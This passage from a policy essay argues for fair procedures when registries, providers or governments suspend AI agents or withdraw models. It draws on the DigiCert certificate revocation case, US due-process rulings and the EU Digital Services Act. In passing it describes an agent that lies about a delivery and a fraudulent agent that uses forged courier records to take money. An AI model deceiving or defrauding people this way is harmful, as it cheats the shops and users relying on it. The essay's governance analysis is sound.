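Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for health benefits, told the court that each of its hundreds of clients had to help replace the certificates, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides on the case, Alegeus also argued that millions of people might lose access to their healthcare accounts, that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, and that DigiCert's mistake had caused the whole problem.

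The court issued a temporary restraining order, which a judge can make without hearing the other side, about an hour after Alegeus asked for it. Alegeus had given the court its main agreement with DigiCert but not the terms of use, which allow DigiCert to revoke a certificate without notice. DigiCert says those terms are part of the main agreement, but it had no chance to tell the judge before the order was issued.

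DigiCert later said that the order covered only one certificate, although its text uses the plural "certificates". Either way, it covered a tiny share of the 83,267, but about an hour later DigiCert gave everyone more time. The order was not the only reason. In a status notice, DigiCert (2024) said that some customers running critical infrastructure could not replace everything in time without interrupting important services, and the company had been discussing this with browser makers. Once customers learned that a delay was possible, so many claimed exceptional circumstances that DigiCert could not review the claims before the new deadline.

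### Whether a court should be able to slow a security rule

The blog post *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) defends the 24-hour rule. If a thief steals a website's key, the owner has to replace the certificate within hours, so a company that has promised its clients a longer notice period is taking a serious risk. A reader replied that Alegeus, the company that sued, had clearly authorised its own certificates. The reader asked what danger a short delay created, and why it shouldn't be weighed against the certain harm of taking healthcare systems offline.

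On the facts of this case, the reader is right. But every authority with an inconvenient revocation would say the same about its own certificates. In its guidance for authorities that miss a deadline, Mozilla specifically rejects the excuse that a faulty certificate is not a security risk. DigiCert's trouble with the claims of exceptional circumstances also suggests that nobody can judge thousands of cases individually in a day. The Forum could set a longer deadline in advance for faults that nobody could realistically exploit. It already allows five days for many other faults.

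Chrome's staff took a middle position. They told DigiCert that they had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. They also accepted that customers faced real difficulties and said they would not punish the company for the delay alone.

Others wanted to prevent customers from doing this again. One commenter on Rowley's report said DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. Another warned that browser makers might shorten the deadline until nobody could get a court order in time. Alegeus went to court to get more notice, but its lawsuit could have led to less notice for every customer. A registry of agents could easily respond to its first lawsuit by giving less notice too.

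At the CA/Browser Forum's Tokyo meeting in March 2025, Brian Holland of Sectigo, a rival authority, suggested requiring authorities to ask the court to dissolve any such order. According to the *Minutes of the F2F 64 Meeting in Tokyo, Japan* (2025), he conceded that this would not have helped DigiCert, because the process takes at least two days, but he thought a published ruling could still inform the next judge. He also said that an authority has to obey a valid order even if the court should not have granted it. DigiCert had already rejected a tougher suggestion, to ban customers who use the courts to avoid revocation, saying it conflicted with Mozilla's policy.

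heise worried that the case could encourage customers to sue over every revocation. That seems unlikely to follow from this order, which settled nothing about the contract and lasted only four days. Courts also refuse such requests. In December 2025 a federal judge declined to make the legal publisher Fastcase restore its database to Alexi, a company that sells AI legal research. LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) quotes the judge's view that Alexi's harm was "primarily economic". Most operators who lose a credential would have the same problem, because what they lose is mainly sales.

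Courts should keep the power to delay a revocation, since a security rule can be wrong or can do far more harm than the fault it addresses. But the Utah court heard only about the people who used Alegeus's platform, and not from anyone who relied on certificates being trustworthy. A registry should therefore have a lawyer ready to appear at an hour's notice and explain briefly why its deadlines exist.

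### What a government owes

When the US government takes something away from a person, the Constitution usually requires some fair procedure. The leading test comes from the case of George Eldridge, who had received disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency told him by letter that it believed his disability had ended, gave its reasons and let him respond in writing. The payments then stopped. Eldridge argued that he was entitled to a hearing before they ended, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

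Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three things to weigh:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguards

Eldridge's interest was substantial, especially as an appeal could take more than a year. But he would get all the missed payments if he won, and the decision depended mainly on medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. The Court contrasted this with *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case that required the government to hold a hearing before it stopped welfare payments. People on welfare might have nothing to live on while they appealed, and their cases often depended on whether someone was telling the truth.

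The same distinction applies to agents. If a registry suspends an agent because somebody has published its secret key, the evidence is much like a medical report, and a hearing would rarely change the result. If a shop says that an agent lied about a delivery, and the operator says the courier gave the agent false records, someone needs to hear from both sides.

Urgent action can come before a hearing. In 1987 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury had charged him with making false statements to the corporation and his bank. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this procedure in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The justices relied on the need to protect depositors and on the grand jury's charge, which gave some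 assurance that the suspension had a sound basis. In *Gilbert v. Homar*, the Court also allowed a state to suspend a public employee without pay before giving him notice or a hearing.

But the hearing has to come soon enough to be useful. In a case summarised by Justia, New York suspended the licence of a racehorse trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act before a hearing, but objected that the law did not assure him a prompt one afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

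Ninety days may be tolerable for a bank president, but a small company with one agent could be out of business by then. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make appeals much faster, but the first appeal would go to the official who gave the order. The Constitution probably permits that. According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, an agency that both investigates and judges does not automatically violate due process. A financial interest in the outcome, however, can disqualify a decision-maker. The Supreme Court disqualified a state board of independent optometrists from judging optometrists employed by corporations, because the board's members stood to gain from the loss of competitors. A registry run by companies with their own shopping agents likewise should not hear an appeal from a rival's agent.

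Notice also has to reach the person it concerns and explain what they can do. A sender who learns that a notice hasn't arrived may have to try again. DigiCert warned customers by email, phone, a status page and a message in their accounts, but many still didn't see the warning in time, and some thought the email was phishing. Its main planned remedy was to support a system that lets customers' software check whether a certificate needs early replacement. Registries could do something similar for agents by sending a signed notice that the operator's software can read, verify and acknowledge.

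### What a private provider owes

None of this binds a private company acting on its own. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional claim against Metropolitan Edison, a privately owned electricity company that had cut off a customer, even though the state regulated the company heavily. Four years later the Court ruled against a utility owned by the city of Memphis, whose customer did have a constitutional right to a fair procedure. EBSCO's *Procedural due process* explains that a public utility has to follow such a procedure before disconnecting a customer if the state allows disconnection only for good cause.

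An operator would be in the same position. If the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend an operator's account, the operator can at least argue that the government has violated the Constitution. If Anthropic suspends the account under its own rules, the operator has to rely on its contract, which usually lets the provider act immediately when it suspects misuse. A large bank may be able to negotiate a week's notice and a named person to call, but a travel firm with one booking agent has to accept the standard terms.

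The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers hosting services, meaning those that store information for their customers. A hosting service must give a customer an explanation when it restricts them for posting illegal material or breaking its terms. The explanation has to give the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether software was involved in making it, and how the customer can contest it. It is due only when the restriction begins, so the service can act without explaining beforehand.

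Online platforms, which store information and spread it to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and cannot decide them by software alone. A customer can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot bind either side. Small companies are generally exempt from these additional duties.

The Act was written for posts and accounts, so it reaches agents unevenly.

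| Who cuts the agent off | Must it give reasons under the Act? | Must it hear complaints under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A social network where the agent posts, or a marketplace where it lists goods | Yes | Yes, unless the company is small |
| A cloud company that stores the agent's program | Yes | No |
| A public directory in which operators list their agents | Probably | Probably, unless it is small |
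| A model provider that only answers requests from the agent's program | Unclear | Probably not |
| A shop that sells only its own goods | Not for refusing an order | No |
| A bank or card network that blocks a payment | No, though payment law may require it | No, though payment law may require it |
| A certificate authority or domain registrar | No | No |

Even in the first row, a service owes an explanation only if the restriction concerns information that the customer provided. A marketplace that removes an agent's false listing has to explain why, but it may not have to if it blocks the agent from browsing under a ban on automated visitors. The Act also exempts deceptive commercial material posted in bulk, so a site would owe no explanation for restricting an agent that floods it with spam.

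The last row would have covered DigiCert's revocations. The Act classes certificate authorities with services that merely pass information along, so an agent registry that only issued certificates would probably escape these duties too. It could then revoke the credential an agent uses everywhere without explaining why, even though a site that deletes one of the agent's posts may have to give an explanation. European lawmakers should close that gap before such registries become important.

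### A day without payments and a model withdrawn indefinitely

A registry or provider could apply the *Mathews* test even where the law does not require it. The test leads to very different results for small and large cut-offs.

| | One agent loses its payment credential for a day | A model used by millions goes offline indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Interest at stake | One operator's sales for a day; users can pay for things themselves | The work of many people and businesses who did nothing wrong, for an unknown time |
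| Risk of error and value of more process | Signed orders and the operator's log will often settle the matter | Experts may disagree, but independent tests could answer some questions within days |
| Public interest in acting at once | High, because stolen money can be hard to recover | Enormous if the danger is real, very small if other models can do the same thing |

Suppose a suspension costs an honest agent's operator $480 in lost profit, and a fraudulent agent takes $4,400 each day it stays connected, as the agent with the forged courier records did. Suspending first is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent is fraudulent is above about 10 per cent. The detector that screened a registry of a million agents was right about only 9 per cent of those it flagged, just below that threshold, but adding an independent second check raised the figure to 91 per cent.

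The registry should therefore make the second check, suspend the agent's ability to pay and send the operator its reasons immediately. A hearing beforehand would give a thief time to finish. The operator's software could send back the user's signed instruction within seconds, and a person should look at the reply the same day. As with Barchi's 15-day suspension, a formal appeal would come too late to shorten the suspension, but it could still clear the agent's record. The registry should also count repeated one-day suspensions together. Otherwise it could keep an agent from working for a month without ever owing its operator a proper hearing.

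Suppose a withdrawal costs two million users $3 each a day. That is $6 million a day, or $108 million over 18 days, which is how long Fable 5 was under export controls in June 2026. Twenty independent testers paid $2,000 a day each would cost $120,000 for three days. If their findings had even a one in ten chance of ending a mistaken withdrawal after three days instead of 18, the expected saving would be $9 million. These numbers are invented, but the saving is so much larger than the cost of the testers that more realistic numbers would probably also justify paying for them.

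Users of the model would also have no equivalent of Eldridge's back payments. A refunded subscription wouldn't make up for a deadline that a business missed while the model was offline. The government should be able to withdraw a model before a hearing only if it reasonably expects serious harm within the few days that a hearing would take. It should give its reasons the same day, in a secret annex if necessary, and it should have to prove its case within about a week. The danger that terrorists are using the model to make a weapon would justify a week offline even if it proved to be a false alarm, but a jailbreak that also works on eight other models can wait for a hearing.

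### Safeguards and the time they take

The simplest safeguard is to make every suspension lapse unless someone renews it. US federal restraining orders issued without hearing the other side already work this way. They last at most 14 days unless the court extends them for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. A payment suspension might lapse after a day and a model's withdrawal after a week.

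An overworked official could miss a renewal deadline and let a dangerous agent back online. If a registry suspends 1,000 agents a day and each renewal takes ten minutes, it needs about 21 people to handle renewals. A registry that can't spend ten minutes reviewing the evidence shouldn't keep an agent offline. It could, however, let a suspension continue automatically if the operator never answers the notice, as many fraudsters won't. The operator has to see each request for renewal. In the Dajaz1 case, the government's renewals were secret, so nobody could point out that it still had no proof.

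A second body could confirm each serious cut-off, as the grand jury in effect did before the bank president's suspension. Reaching that body at night would waste hours, so it should normally confirm the cut-off afterwards, and the cut-off should end if the body hasn't confirmed it by a fixed time. The body also needs its own evidence. Ballard Spahr's *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (2024) describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, persuaded a federal judge in Utah to freeze the assets of the cryptocurrency company DEBT Box and put a receiver in charge. The company had no chance to respond, and the judge later found that the regulator had misrepresented important facts.

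For an agent, the second body might be another registry with no competing customers, or a panel that can run its own tests on the agent's logs. For a model, it should be a court with access to independent technical advice. Secret intelligence makes the court's review harder, but judges already handle classified evidence in other cases.

Published logs would let outsiders see who gets suspended and why. Under the Digital Services Act, larger platforms have to send explanations of their moderation decisions to a public database, with personal data removed. The database contains billions of entries, most of them brief and standardised, so it is more useful for spotting patterns than for judging any one decision. Police might object that a public entry would warn an attacker's accomplices or reveal an unrepaired flaw. The registry can publish the time and type of the suspension first, then add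 the reasons once the flaw is fixed or after perhaps 90 days, whichever comes first. This would not delay the suspension, because software can write the first entry.

Compensation is more likely to slow a stop. An official who might have to pay for a mistake will hesitate, and with a fast agent a few minutes can matter. The money should therefore come from a common fund, not the official's own budget. In the earlier example, a registry with a million agents wrongly suspended 100 good ones when it used the independent second check. Compensating them at $480 each would cost $48,000, or about five cents per registered agent. If the registry acted on the detector alone, it would wrongly suspend 9,990 and owe about $4.8 million. A fund that charged each registry according to its mistakes would give registries a good reason to pay for the second check.

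People who ask for a suspension should also bear some of the risk. A private company that wants a restraining order from a US federal court normally has to post a bond in case the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, and it rarely pays for such mistakes. In the DEBT Box case, a court ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to pay about $1.8 million, but only because of the agency's conduct. A company that wants a competitor's agent cut off everywhere should have to post a bond, but a shop that reports a $40 fraud should not, since that would discourage honest complaints.

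Users are the easiest people to leave out of notice and appeal procedures. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval to receive public funds, even though they might have to move. The Court reasoned that the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. On that reasoning, people who depend on a withdrawn model would have no constitutional right to a hearing, so that right would have to come from Congress or the contract.

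If every user could appeal, two million appeals might arrive on the first day, and someone would have to read them while the danger continued. A group of users could instead choose one representative to appear at the operator's hearing. The cut-off should stay in force during an appeal unless a judge says otherwise, which also removes the main reason to file a weak appeal. DigiCert refused to build a form for requesting delays because customers would have taken it to mean that delays were allowed. A form for correcting mistakes after a suspension has begun would not have that effect.

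A shop that reports an agent to a registry should also be able to appeal if the registry rejects its report. The Digital Services Act gives a similar right to people who report illegal material, letting them complain if the platform decides to leave it up. Without this right, the registry will hear appeals only from people who want it to do less.

Many users will care more about what happens to their work than about a hearing. An agent that loses its credentials may have booked half of a holiday and hold the only copy of the itinerary. The operator, or whoever ordered the cut-off, should let the user download her records and see which orders are still pending, so that she can finish or cancel them herself. Neither step requires turning the agent back on.
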